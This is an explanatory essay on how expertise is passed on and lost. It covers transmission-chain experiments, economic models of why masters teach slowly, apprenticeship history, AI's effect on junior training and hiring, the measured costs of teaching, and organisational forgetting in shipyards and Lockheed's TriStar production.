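### Questions and records

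Learners can also reduce the loss by learning from more than one person. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues on difficult tasks such as tying complex knots. Over the generations, groups whose learners could each watch five people did markedly better than chains whose learners could each watch only one.

Conversation also helps. Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, taught 1,348 people procedures for choosing spaces in a virtual car park with a partner. Everyone had to pass a test on their procedure before starting. When partners had learned different procedures and couldn't talk, only 11% of pairs used either one faithfully. Up to five minutes of typed chat halfway through raised this to 52%. The study tested a single handover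 rather than a long chain, but it suggests that a short exchange can preserve a procedure that people would otherwise simplify or drop.

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) used AI agents (programs built on language models) to separate causes of loss that are hard to separate in people. The agents played games with hidden rules. Each played one life and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent. After eight lives, the chain had got about as far as a single agent with a full memory had after four.

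Replacing the agent caused no loss if the new one received the complete record. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writer could consult the records of all earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 70–82% of the loss in the games with the largest losses. Human chains do not always fall behind. Liu cites a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of eight people, with two lives each, left messages about unfamiliar video games and improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives.

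### From five minutes to a career

None of these experiments gives a loss rate that applies to surgeons or engineers. The teachers were mostly strangers who had only just learned the task, and the lessons lasted minutes, whereas a stone-flaking apprenticeship takes several years. Morgan and colleagues think that longer lessons, with practice in between, would have made the benefit of teaching last longer. They also suspect that more time would at first have widened the gaps between their five conditions, and that the gaps would have closed only after extensive learning.

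Loss rates measured on simple tasks may be too low for a profession, where a learner can miss far more, even if the short lessons push those rates up. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* cites work by Caldwell and colleagues in which people could learn simple knots by looking at them or watching someone tie them, but needed active teaching for complex ones.

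Unlike the students in the flint chains, most professionals can learn from several colleagues, consult books and finished work, and practise for decades before they teach anyone. The number of handovers also matters. Ten handovers take three centuries in a craft where each generation works for 30 years, but only 20 years in an office where people change jobs every two years. Each newcomer to the office also has much less time to learn what the last person left out.

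The tutors in the flint experiment had a good reason to teach everything they knew, because whenever the rules allowed them to teach, Morgan and colleagues paid them more if their pupils did well.

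## Why masters have an interest in teaching slowly

Unlike the flint tutors, most masters don't earn a bonus when a pupil does well. A pupil who has learned the whole craft can leave and use it elsewhere, and then the master gains nothing more from having taught it. A master may therefore teach slowly even when the craft is easy to teach.

The economist Gary Becker argued that a firm that pays to teach general skills, meaning skills that other employers also want, loses its money if a rival hires the trainee. He expected trainees to pay for the training themselves, for instance by working for low wages. But a novice usually has no savings, and a lender can't repossess a skill if the borrower stops paying. The novice could promise to pay the master later, but once he knows everything she knows, he has little reason to keep the promise. He can offer his labour instead, but she can count on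 it only while he still has something to learn from her.

The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo modeled how a master in this position would pace her teaching, first in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013) and then in a 2017 article of the same name. They assume that she can pass on everything instantly and without effort, so any delay in the model comes from the bargain between her and her apprentice.

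### The most profitable pace

Let *V* be the value of full knowledge to someone free to use it, counting everything they will produce from then on. Let *r* be the discount rate, which measures how much less people value money that arrives a year later. Training lasts *T* years, during which the master takes everything the novice produces.

A novice who has reached time *t* must wait another *T* − *t* years before he knows everything and can keep his earnings. At time *t* that prospect is worth *V* × e^(−*r*(*T* − *t*)), where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. If the knowledge he already has is worth more than this, he leaves. The master wants him to be as productive as possible without leaving, so she teaches him exactly up to the limit:

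value of his knowledge at time *t* = *V* × e^(−*r*(*T* − *t*)).

Knowledge produces a yearly income of *r* times its value, just as a bond pays interest. The master therefore collects *r* × *V* × e^(−*r*(*T* − *t*)) a year at time *t*. To find what this is worth to her at the start of training, multiply it by e^(−*rt*). The *t* cancels out, so every year of training contributes the same amount, and over *T* years

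master's profit = *rT* × e^(−*rT*) × *V*.

Extending the training gives her more years of income but makes each year worth less. The two effects balance at *T* = 1/*r*.

At a discount rate of 10%, training takes ten years. The novice starts with enough free teaching to produce 37% (1/e) of an expert's output. He reaches 61% after five years and 100% after ten. If the most useful lessons come first, he may need much less than 37% of the master's knowledge to produce 37% of her output.

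The table shows how training of different lengths would divide *V* at the same discount rate.

| Length of training | Master's share | Novice's share | Lost through delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (she teaches everything at once) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 year | 9% | 90% | under 1% |
| 5 years | 30% | 61% | 9% |
| 10 years | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 20 years | 27% | 14% | 59% |

The novice learns everything, but slowly. The 26% is the extra output he would have produced if he had known everything from the start.

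Garicano and Rayo divide time into separate periods but reach the same result. Training lasts 1 + 1/|ln *δ*| periods, where *δ* is the value today of one pound received next period. If *δ* is written as e^(−*r*), this is one period for the opening gift and 1/*r* periods after it. With yearly payments and an interest rate of 10%, the master does equally well from ten payments or eleven.

More patient novices have longer apprenticeships, because they will wait longer for the rest of the knowledge and the master can take advantage of that. At a discount rate of 5%, the most profitable length for the master is 20 years.

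### When masters would teach faster

The result requires that the novice has no money, can leave at any time and can use the knowledge just as well elsewhere. The master must also be able to control how fast the novice learns, which is harder if he picks up the craft simply by working near her.

A novice with only one possible teacher can't speed up his training with a small payment. Garicano and Rayo find that training leaves him with a gain worth 37% of *V*, so the master can charge an entry fee of up to that amount without teaching any faster. Only a larger fee buys faster teaching, and a novice who could pay the full *V* would learn everything at once. When masters compete, smaller payments can also help. If there are as many masters as novices, one possible outcome in the model is that every master teaches everything immediately for free.

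How fast a master teaches also depends on how the novice's skill affects her. A law partner teaches faster if a junior's growing skill improves the firm's reputation or saves her from answering questions. She teaches more slowly if the junior will later compete for her customers, for much the same reason that rival laser laboratories kept details from each other. Training is also shorter when the knowledge works best with something the master owns, such as a factory or a trademark, because the novice then has less reason to leave.

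Nobody can learn a craft instantly, so *Working to Learn*, by Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo, adds a limit on how fast the novice can learn. In their model, the master at first teaches as fast as the novice can learn, then deliberately slows down while gradually raising the novice's pay. The slow phase remains even if the novice has a lot of bargaining power. The paper compares this to a PhD, in which students get most of their training in the first years and later have to work as research and teaching assistants. If the paper is right, deliberate delay is most likely in the late stages of a long apprenticeship.

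There is little direct evidence that masters deliberately teach slowly. Garicano and Rayo point out that consulting firms, whose partners are usually specialists, move juniors between industries and clients, which keeps a junior from becoming good enough at one kind of work to set up alone. They also quote a former litigator on young lawyers who spend 3,000 hours a year on drudgery such as changing the dates on documents. But a firm may rotate juniors to find out what suits them, and it needs someone to do the routine work.

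### Families, clans, guilds and markets

A master can also cheat by taking the apprentice's fee or labour and then hardly teaching. Apprenticeship contracts alone could not prevent this, because nobody could write down in advance what the master should teach, how well and how fast. De la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2018) compare four institutions that dealt with this problem in preindustrial apprenticeship.

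Parents want their children to do well, so they have good reason to teach them properly, but the children learn only what their parents know. A clan can punish a member who cheats a relative, which lets young people learn from a wider circle of kin. Guilds (associations of masters in a trade) supervised their members, so an apprentice could safely learn from a stranger, although guilds also restricted competition. In a market, courts enforce agreements between any master and any apprentice.

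The best techniques can spread faster when learners have a wider choice of teachers, as Thompson and colleagues later found with their sorting puzzles. De la Croix and his co-authors argue that guilds, and the custom of working for other masters after an apprenticeship, help explain why Western Europe pulled ahead of regions where craftsmen taught mainly their relatives. Their case rests on a model and broad comparisons between regions, which also differed in many other ways.

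### Did long terms repay real costs?

From 1563, English law required an apprenticeship of at least seven years in many trades. A common explanation for such long terms is that beginners ate, spoiled materials and took up the master's time, so the master needed several years of skilled work from them to get the money back.

The historian Patrick Wallis (2008), in *Apprenticeship and Training in Premodern England*, found that a high proportion of apprenticeships in seventeenth-century London ended before the agreed term. This is good evidence that masters did not make a large early investment that only the final years repaid, since they would have lost heavily whenever an apprentice left early. Wallis proposes that masters and apprentices spread the costs and repayments over the term so that neither lost much if it ended early.

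It fits Garicano and Rayo's model somewhat better. In the model, no novice leaves early, but the master teaches him so much that he is always close to leaving. A quarrel or a slightly better offer would make him go.

But a long apprenticeship doesn't prove that teaching was slow. If courts and guilds could hold an apprentice for seven years, the master would profit most by teaching him everything quickly and keeping a skilled worker's output for the rest of the term. To tell whether masters held back, historians would need to know what apprentices could do in each year of training.

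Garicano and Rayo also calculate the shortest training that covers a master's costs. If teaching costs her 20% of *V* and the discount rate is 10%, she needs about 2.6 years of the novice's output to break even, but the most profitable term is still ten years. Training costs can therefore explain only part of a long term.

The two explanations also make opposite predictions about patience. When people become more patient, terms set to maximise profit get longer, but terms set only to cover a given cost get shorter, because the novice will hand over more each year in return for future knowledge. This is difficult to test in England, where a master and apprentice could not lawfully agree to a term shorter than the legal minimum.

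The question matters for policy because, if masters stretch out training for profit, a limit on its length would make them teach faster. But in 2003 Malcomson and colleagues proposed longer apprenticeships and a subsidy for each one completed, because they were worried about trainees leaving too soon. And if a limit left a master too little time to recover her costs, she would refuse to teach at all.

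### AI and the number e

Junior professionals still do routine work in exchange for much of their training. Garicano's *The AI Becker problem*, in Silicon Continent, gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review. This income covers the junior's salary and gives the firm a reason to train them. If AI reviews the contracts, the junior has less to offer in return. Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that apprentices are losing what they trade for knowledge.

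AI can also make experts more productive, which makes expertise more worth learning. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) compares the two effects by dividing the value of what a fully trained person produces with AI by the value of what AI produces alone. If this "expertise leverage ratio" is above e, apprenticeships are guaranteed to be at least as profitable as they were before AI, and their length doesn't change. Below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may end it. Another version of the paper, *A Theory of Career Viability* (2025), replaces AI's output in the ratio with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

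The simple model of the master's profit suggests where the number comes from. Without AI, the master does best by starting the novice at 1/e of an expert's output. If AI alone produces less than that, the novice is already more useful than AI on the first day. If AI alone produces more, she has to give him a larger free start before his work is worth anything to her, and she has less left to sell. With a ratio *R* below e, this sketch gives

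length of training = ln(*R*)/*r*, and master's profit = *V* × ln(*R*)/*R*.

At a discount rate of 10%, a ratio of 2 shortens training from ten years to about seven but only reduces the profit from 37% of *V* to 35%. With a ratio of 1.2, training lasts less than two years and the profit is 15% of *V*. If taking on a novice costs the master 20% of *V*, she stops taking them on when the ratio drops below about 1.3.

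So up to a point, AI would make masters teach faster, because it removes the easy work they could otherwise keep novices doing for years. Eventually, though, the profit may become too small for masters to bother teaching. A ratio below e doesn't make this inevitable, since AI may also raise *V*, and a smaller share of a larger sum can still be worth having. Garicano (2025) adds in *AI and the Future of Talent* that the risk is greatest where it costs a lot to bring new recruits into a firm.

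A law firm can't use the model to find out whether its own ratio is 5 or 1.5. It would have to measure what its trained lawyers produce with AI and what AI produces without them, and both figures change as AI improves. If AI comes close to doing the whole job alone, the ratio approaches 1 and the master gains almost nothing from training anyone.

Kellogg Insight lists some possible remedies. Trainees could accept lower pay for a long period after training, though this would need a binding contract. Governments could offer grants or loans, and universities could teach students enough to be more useful than AI when they start work. Singapore already refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certified training of this kind, according to Silicon Continent.

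### Learning from worse teachers

Garicano and Rayo worry that firms will stop training novices. Ide shows how automation could do lasting damage even if every novice still has a job. In Ide's model, novices end up matching their teachers, so progress depends on how many novices work beside the best teachers.

In Ide's numerical example, each working expert needs 1.7 novices, so with equal numbers of each, the best 59% of experts employ all the novices and the others produce nothing. When machines take over some of the novices' tasks, each expert needs only 1.2. The best experts then hire fewer novices, and the remaining novices go to weaker experts who previously had none, so the best 83% of experts now teach. Novices learn from worse teachers on average and become worse teachers themselves.

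If *n* is the number of novices per expert, output in the long run grows each generation by a factor of

*n*^*θ*,

where *θ* is larger when the top experts are further ahead of the others. With *θ* at 0.5, growth falls from about 30% per generation to about 10%. Output still jumps by 68% when the machines arrive, partly because they do the tasks better than novices and partly because more experts can now work. But by the third generation, output is slightly below what it would have been without them. Ide chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they don't forecast when or whether this would happen.

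Novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no money, and wages can't fall below zero. The best experts therefore don't consider the full value of their novices' future skill when they decide whether to automate. Ide connects this with the large number of applicants to elite firms such as McKinsey, which accepts 0.6% of them. As Ide acknowledges, the low rate may also reflect how carefully McKinsey selects people, so it is weak evidence for this mechanism.

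Several changes to the model can weaken or reverse the result. If machines save experts enough time, each expert can run more projects and employ more novices overall, even though each project needs fewer. New kinds of work for novices would have a similar effect. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing doesn't harm their learning, and an expert with fewer novices may teach each one better. Growth in the basic model comes entirely from spreading what the best experts already know, so the model should matter less in fields where most progress comes from new discoveries.

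Other economists study how workers learn from practice rather than from teachers. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) assume that people must do junior tasks before they can do senior ones, so automating junior tasks reduces the later supply of experienced workers. They find that employment has fallen more in industries where automation is concentrated in junior tasks. In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) also assume that workers learn from the tasks they perform, and study how automation affects their move into management.

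### What has happened to junior hiring

Ide reviews several studies that suggest AI is already replacing some junior workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell by 9% at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative decline in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Neither study found a similar effect on senior workers. The second study used American payroll data up to July 2025, and according to Garicano, the losses it found were concentrated where AI does the work itself rather than helping a person do it.

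These are relative declines, so they don't mean that 9% or 16% of junior workers lost their jobs. Junior employment could be growing everywhere, but more slowly in the exposed firms or occupations. Both studies accounted for several other economic trends, which makes them more convincing than the general rise in graduate unemployment. Garicano calls evidence like that general rise the weakest type of correlation and notes that firms were also correcting for overhiring in 2021.

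Results elsewhere are mixed. Ide cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment and wages rose for younger workers after AI spread. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that Johnston and Makridis's data were not detailed enough. In Brazil, de Souza found that AI displaced young people in administrative jobs but helped them in production jobs. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that many workers used chatbots and reorganised their tasks, with little measurable effect on earnings.

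In a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, reported in McKinsey Quarterly, those who expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year outnumbered those who expected a decrease by nearly three to one. Actual hiring may differ. A third of employers in the survey also said AI had already reduced the basic tasks from which juniors learn. If they are right, juniors could be learning less even at firms that hire more of them, and employment figures would not show it.

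None of the hiring studies that Ide reviews follows young workers to their next job, so they can't show whether AI is moving novices to worse teachers. The only evidence is anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Research on other disruptions suggests that such moves could have lasting effects. Oyer found that economists who finished their training when academic jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. Arellano-Bover found in Spanish records that people whose first employer was large later earned more, apparently in part because they had learned more there.

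## What teaching costs the people who teach

Even teachers who share freely give up time they could have spent on their own work. Researchers have measured this loss among software engineers, sales agents and surgeons, and it ranges from almost nothing to a sizeable share of an expert's output.

### Software engineers in one building or two

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) measures what software engineers gain and lose by sitting near each other. It compares teams at the headquarters of a large American online retailer. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. The split was often a matter of chance, such as whether a new colleague could find a free desk near the rest of the team. The latest version, from June 2026, follows the firm from 2019 to 2024.

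Before an engineer's change to the main code goes live, colleagues review it and write comments. The average change, which the researchers call a program, adds 346 lines and receives 6.5 comments. While the offices were open, engineers on one-building teams received 1.92 more comments per program than engineers on two-building teams. When the pandemic closed both buildings in 2020, the gap narrowed to 0.57. The effect of sitting together is the difference between the two gaps:

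1.92 − 0.57 = 1.35 comments per program.

The estimate rises to 1.47, or 18.3%, after adjusting for lasting differences between individual engineers. Comments from people outside the team did not change significantly, so one-building teams probably did not simply have work that needed more review.

New and young engineers benefited most from sitting with their teammates. The effect was 2.03 comments per program for engineers with less than 16 months at the firm and 2.47 for those under 29. Engineers aged 29 or over had no clear loss of feedback when the offices closed. If even one teammate sat in the other building, the engineers who still sat together exchanged 14.5% less feedback, probably because the whole team moved its daily meeting online.

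Senior engineers gave most of the feedback, and those on one-building teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the main code base than those on two-building teams. A typical engineer wrote about two a month. The gap disappeared once everyone worked from home. In 2023, after the firm told staff to come in three days a week, a different comparison again showed a gap. Engineers whose teammates all worked at headquarters wrote 11.7% fewer programs than engineers with distant teammates, and the difference was concentrated among the more experienced.

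Written comments alone can't account for this loss. Sitting together added about 27 words of feedback per program, so an engineer who wrote two programs a month received roughly 50 extra words a month. Senior engineers presumably spent far more time reading code and explaining it aloud, which the data don't record. But they may also have lost time to interruptions and chat, so 0.76 programs a month is probably closer to an upper limit on the output lost to teaching than to the actual loss.

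The juniors kept some of what they had learned. During the closures, when everyone received similar amounts of feedback, engineers who had been on one-building teams were 2.4 percentage points less likely to add files that someone deleted within six months. They were also 3.1 points less likely to introduce a bug so serious that the firm undid the whole change. When Emanuel and colleagues compared only engineers who now worked on the same team, the difference in deleted files remained, but the difference in bugs was no longer statistically significant.

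Other employers seem to have noticed the training. During the closures, 1.2% of engineers from one-building teams left for a better job each month, compared with 0.9% of those from two-building teams. By the end, almost a quarter of the engineers from one-building teams had left, compared with about a sixth of those from two-building teams. The 2023 version of the paper reported that proximity slowed pay rises at first and increased them later, but the 2026 version finds similar pay in both kinds of team. The retailer therefore gave up some of its senior engineers' output to train others, and rival firms partly benefited, as Becker predicted for general skills.

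During the closures the retailer also hired fewer young engineers. People under 29 made up less than a third of its new hires, compared with more than half when the offices were open. Emanuel and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened across the United States. Between 2017–19 and 2022–24, unemployment rose among young graduates in occupations that people can do from home, but not among older graduates in the same occupations. By a rough calculation, remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among all young graduates. It attributes all of an unexplained difference to remote work, and the researchers advise caution. Still, the gap opened before generative AI spread, so AI can't be the only reason young graduates have struggled to find work.

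### A cheap and quick transfer in a call centre

Teaching cost far less at an American call centre that sells television, phone and internet services. Incoming calls go to agents at random, so differences in sales mostly reflect the agents. An agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) reports a four-week experiment there in 2017. The researchers gave 653 agents randomly chosen partners and randomised, by sales manager, what each pair received.

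Some pairs got a worksheet that prompted them to describe their hardest calls, ask each other for advice and write down the advice. If they handed it in, they got a free lunch where they could keep talking. Other pairs competed for prizes, worth about $50, for the largest improvement in joint revenue per call. Some pairs had both the meetings and the prizes. The control pairs had neither, but the firm published every pair's joint scores, including theirs.

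| What pairs received | Gain in revenue per call during the four weeks | Gain 20 weeks after the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 24% | 18–21% |
| Prizes | 13% | None detectable |
| Meetings and prizes | Similar to meetings alone | 18–21% |

The published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* puts the average gain from the meetings at more than 15%, again lasting at least 20 weeks.

The prizes probably made people try harder for a month, whereas the meetings taught them something. Weak sellers improved most when they had a strong partner. Strong sellers' sales held steady when they were paired with weak ones, so they gave up no measurable output. Between 72% and 82% of the worksheets contained specific advice, such as how to pitch a bundle of products or handle problems with a customer's credit check. The rest offered only encouragement, such as "stay positive".

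People could put everything on those worksheets into words, and the agents already knew who the best sellers were, but they lacked an occasion to ask them. One agent told the researchers that an "intimidation factor" had kept her from approaching colleagues. The large gap in performance looked like a difference in talent, but part of it closed after a few conversations.

The result also limits how far deliberate withholding can explain slow transfer. If strong sellers had been guarding their methods, prizes for joint results should have led them to share more, but adding prizes to the meetings made little difference. But helping a colleague rarely affected an agent's own commission, so the result may not apply to masters whose pupils become competitors.

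*Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?* tested mentoring for new agents at the same firm in 2019. Mentored newcomers met an experienced colleague for half an hour a week over four weeks. When the firm assigned mentors without giving newcomers a choice, the mentored newcomers' daily revenue over the first two months was 19% higher than that of newcomers without mentors, and about 45% of the effect remained in months three to six. When newcomers could choose whether to take part, mentoring had no detectable effect on those who opted in. The weakest recruits were the most likely to opt out, and they also gained the most from a mentor, which explains about a third of the difference between the mandatory and voluntary programs.

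Mentoring 127 newcomers in the compulsory version of the programme cost the firm $97,000, including the sales that mentors missed while they were in meetings, and brought in an extra $536,000 in revenue over six months. That is about $760 in costs and $4,200 in revenue (not profit) per newcomer. Although the mentoring took only two hours per person, another 217 recruits could not join the programme, largely because the firm had too few mentors available when they started.

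### Longer operations

Surgeons learn by operating on patients under supervision, so hospitals can measure some of the time that teaching takes. American hip-fracture operations took an average of 80 minutes with a resident (a doctor in specialist training), 27% longer than the 63 minutes they took without one, according to *Assessing resident participation and its effect on postoperative complications*. Serious complications affecting the whole body were about equally common, at 10.3% with a resident and 9.1% without.

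Hospitals may give trainees different patients, so a simple comparison of operating times can mislead. *Longer operative times but equally safe* matched similar women having keyhole surgery for early endometriosis, and found that trainees took 10.5% longer. In *The Impact of Resident Involvement on Surgery for Pelvic Organ Prolapse*, an expert surgeon took 49 minutes longer, or about 30%, when assisted by a resident instead of a physician assistant, who is already trained. This comes close to measuring the time teaching adds, because the surgeon has an assistant either way. Keyhole bowel operations in *Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery in Resident Training* took a median of 340 minutes with residents and 290 with specialists.

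Teaching can have drawbacks other than extra time. *How safe is teaching radical cystectomy?*, a Swiss study of 1,304 bladder removals, found that operations took almost the same time with and without teaching, at 330 and 332 minutes. But complications during the operation occurred in 9.3% of teaching cases and 2.4% of the others. Patients in teaching cases did better on some other measures, including infections, so differences between the patients may account for part of the gap in complications.

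How long the extra operating time lasts depends on what counts as having learned. The prolapse study cites research in which operating times fell after roughly 15 to 30 cases, but becoming as fast as an expert takes longer. *Does the direct anterior learning curve persist after fellowship training?* followed three surgeons through their first 100 hip replacements by the direct anterior approach after they had finished specialist training. They averaged 108 minutes over their first 25 cases and 85 over their last 25, which was still about a quarter longer than a senior colleague's steady 68.

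An extra 17 minutes per operation adds up to about 8.5 hours over 30 operations and 28 hours over 100. That is modest for one procedure, but a surgeon has to learn many, and each extra minute also occupies an anaesthetist, nurses and an operating theatre.

### Why tutoring does not scale

The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed in 1984 that one-to-one tutoring could raise a pupil's results by two standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil above about 98% of those in an ordinary class. Few societies could afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom wanted teachers to find group methods that worked as well, a challenge he called the "2 sigma problem".

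Bloom's evidence came from small experiments by two doctoral students. Their tutored pupils also took regular tests and went back over what they got wrong. Pupils who did this in a normal-sized class gained about one standard deviation, so individual attention accounted for only about half of the two-standard-deviation gain. No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading* adds that the pupils improved in a very narrow subject over a very short period.

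Other studies have rarely found gains so large. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* cites a 1982 review of 65 studies by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik, in which the average gain was 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil up by about 13 percentile points. Only one of the 65 studies, with just 32 tutored students, reported a gain of two standard deviations. A third of a standard deviation is still a good result in education, where most programmes achieve 0.1 or less.

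Even this smaller gain shrinks in large programmes. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) found that effects in the trials most like large American programmes to raise test scores were only a third to a half as large as in the full sample. These effects also fell steeply as programmes grew. The latest version of the review, which covers 282 randomised trials, suggests that a package of good design features can prevent some of the decline.

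A teacher can teach a class of 25 for an hour, but needs 25 hours to give each pupil an hour alone. A school system that wants tutoring for everyone must therefore recruit many more tutors, who may be less able than its existing teachers. According to No More Marking, one of the experiments behind Bloom's claim had three pupils per tutor instead of one in two of its year groups, because there were not enough undergraduate tutors.

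### From ten experts to a thousand

Adults who teach a profession face the same arithmetic, except that their pupils can become teachers. Suppose a new field has ten experts and needs 1,000 more. Each expert can take two novices at a time, training lasts three years, and every novice can teach as soon as it ends. Each expert adds two more, so the number of experts triples every three years. After *k* rounds of training, the number of people trained is

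10 × (3ᵏ − 1).

| Years since the start | Teachers in this round | Novices trained in this round | Total trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| 9 | 90 | 180 | 260 |
| 12 | 270 | 540 | 800 |
| 15 | 100 of the 810 available | 200 | 1,000 |

If an expert spends four hours a week teaching each novice, 50 weeks a year, then training one novice over three years takes 600 hours of the expert's time. Training 1,000 people takes 600,000 hours, or 300 years of full-time work. An expert with two novices spends eight hours of a 40-hour week teaching. During the fourth round, when all 270 experts are teaching, the field loses the work of 54 full-time experts.

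Having more teachers shortens the wait but doesn't change the total number of hours. If only the original ten experts taught, the job would take 150 years. If half the newly trained people taught, it would take 18 years instead of 15. Growth is slow at first because there are few teachers, and after six years the field has trained only 80 people.

Some skill may also be lost with each handover. Someone trained in the fifth round could be five handovers from an original expert. The field could avoid most of those long chains by choosing its last 100 teachers carefully, because the ten original experts and the 80 people they trained themselves could teach 180 of the final 200 novices.

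Mentoring 1,000 people the way the call centre did would take only 2,000 hours, one three-hundredth as much. But those mentors were helping people who had already finished a two-week course sell more, rather than training people for a profession from scratch.

### The burden of knowledge

Three years of training may not be enough for the next generation, which has more to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones worked out the consequences in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Inventors must learn what others in their field already know before they can add to it. As that knowledge grows, they can either study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or specialise more narrowly, which makes them more dependent on a team. Either way, each researcher contributes less, so a country needs more of them to keep progressing at the same rate.

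Jones tested this with records of American inventors. Their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade in the late twentieth century. Inventors also became less likely to switch fields, and their teams grew by about 17% per decade. In separate work on Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors, Jones estimated that they began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. They did not make up for the late start by producing more after middle age.

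In the patent records, inventors in fields with more to learn did not start noticeably later than others. Jones reconciles this with the theory by arguing that people entering a demanding field choose a narrower speciality rather than a longer education. Consistent with his explanation, inventors in those fields were more specialised and worked in larger teams.

People may also start later for reasons unrelated to how much there is to know. Employers may demand more degrees than the work requires, and young scientists may have to wait for scarce jobs and grants. Some of the extra years may be the deliberate delay that Fudenberg and colleagues see in the later years of a PhD. Teams could have grown because email and cheap flights made collaboration easier.

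Knowledge doesn't always accumulate, either. A new theory can make much of the old material unnecessary, and good textbooks shorten the rest. Jones and Bruce Weinberg found in 2011 that Nobel laureates in physics did their prize-winning work at unusually young ages while quantum mechanics was new, and at older ages afterwards.

The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a more direct test, because it gave Western mathematicians access to a large body of work they had barely known. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis found that research teams then grew more in the branches of mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strongest. Email and cheap flights were available to every branch, so they can't easily explain the difference. The study is good evidence that more knowledge leads to more teamwork, but it doesn't test whether more knowledge also lengthens training.

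## Skills lost when production stops or a scientist dies

The inventors Jones studied start late because knowledge keeps accumulating, but some knowledge also disappears. A factory that lays off workers may later need more labour to make the same product, and a scientist's former collaborators may publish less after the scientist dies. Such losses help show where a skill was kept. If performance drops when particular people leave, they probably had something that nobody else had. If the work goes on just as well after a complete change of staff, either the skill was in the machines and procedures or the newcomers learned it quickly.

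### The learning curve

Factories usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. The engineer T. P. Wright noticed in 1936 that each new aeroplane of a given type took less labour and material than the ones before. His figures gave rise to the "20 percent learning curve", in which the inputs for each plane fall by 20% every time total output doubles. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. In general,

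hours for plane *n* = hours for the first plane × *n*^(−*b*),

where *b* is about 0.32 for a 20% curve. Most of the saving comes early. This factory needs only eight planes to cut its hours roughly in half, but it has to build more than 60 to halve them again.

The formula gives a plane built ten years ago the same weight as one built last month, even though factories lose experience when workers leave and when those who stay get out of practice. Economists call the resulting loss of productivity organisational forgetting. Nelson and Winter expected something like it, since they thought organisations "remember a routine largely by exercising it".

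### Wartime ships

The best-known evidence of organisational forgetting comes from the Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels that the United States built during the Second World War. Sixteen shipyards delivered 2,699 of them in four years, according to *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999). *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, 1990) estimates from the yards' records that a yard lost about 25% of its accumulated experience every month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building for a year would keep only about 3% of it (0.75¹² ≈ 0.03).

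They also found that yards that started later were more productive from the beginning, so some knowledge had passed between yards. But once a yard was running, it no longer seemed to benefit from what other yards were learning.

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) casts doubt on the rapid forgetting. Thompson used primary sources in the National Archives and allowed for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches to a less familiar kind of ship will need more labour even if its workers have forgotten nothing. Thompson's estimates of forgetting were much lower than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". The Liberty ships are therefore poor evidence that organisations forget quickly, although people still cite them for it.

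### The Lockheed TriStar

The evidence for forgetting is stronger at Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners in California between 1970 and 1984. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses the labour hours for almost every plane. Forgetting is hard to detect in military aircraft factories because they usually work at a steady pace, but Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year as airlines' orders rose and fell.

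At first the TriStar followed a normal learning curve. By the 112th plane, in the fifth year of production, the labour needed per plane had fallen to 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Labour hours then rose to a second peak with the 181st plane in March 1980.

Benkard considered several other explanations. A strike in 1977 came when Lockheed was building few planes, and the second peak in labour came more than two years after the strike ended. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output had recovered. Lockheed also introduced a shorter model, the L-1011-500, in 1978. Building two models at once could have raised costs, but that doesn't explain why the new model took more and more labour over its first two years.

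Benkard's explanation was that experience fades unless the factory keeps building:

experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes built last month.

In Benkard's model, a factory keeps 96% of its experience each month, so one that stopped production for a year would keep 61% (0.96¹²). Labour per plane is proportional to experience raised to the power −0.63, so the next plane would need about 36% more labour than if the factory had lost nothing. Adding forgetting accounted for more than three quarters of the variation that the standard model had left unexplained.

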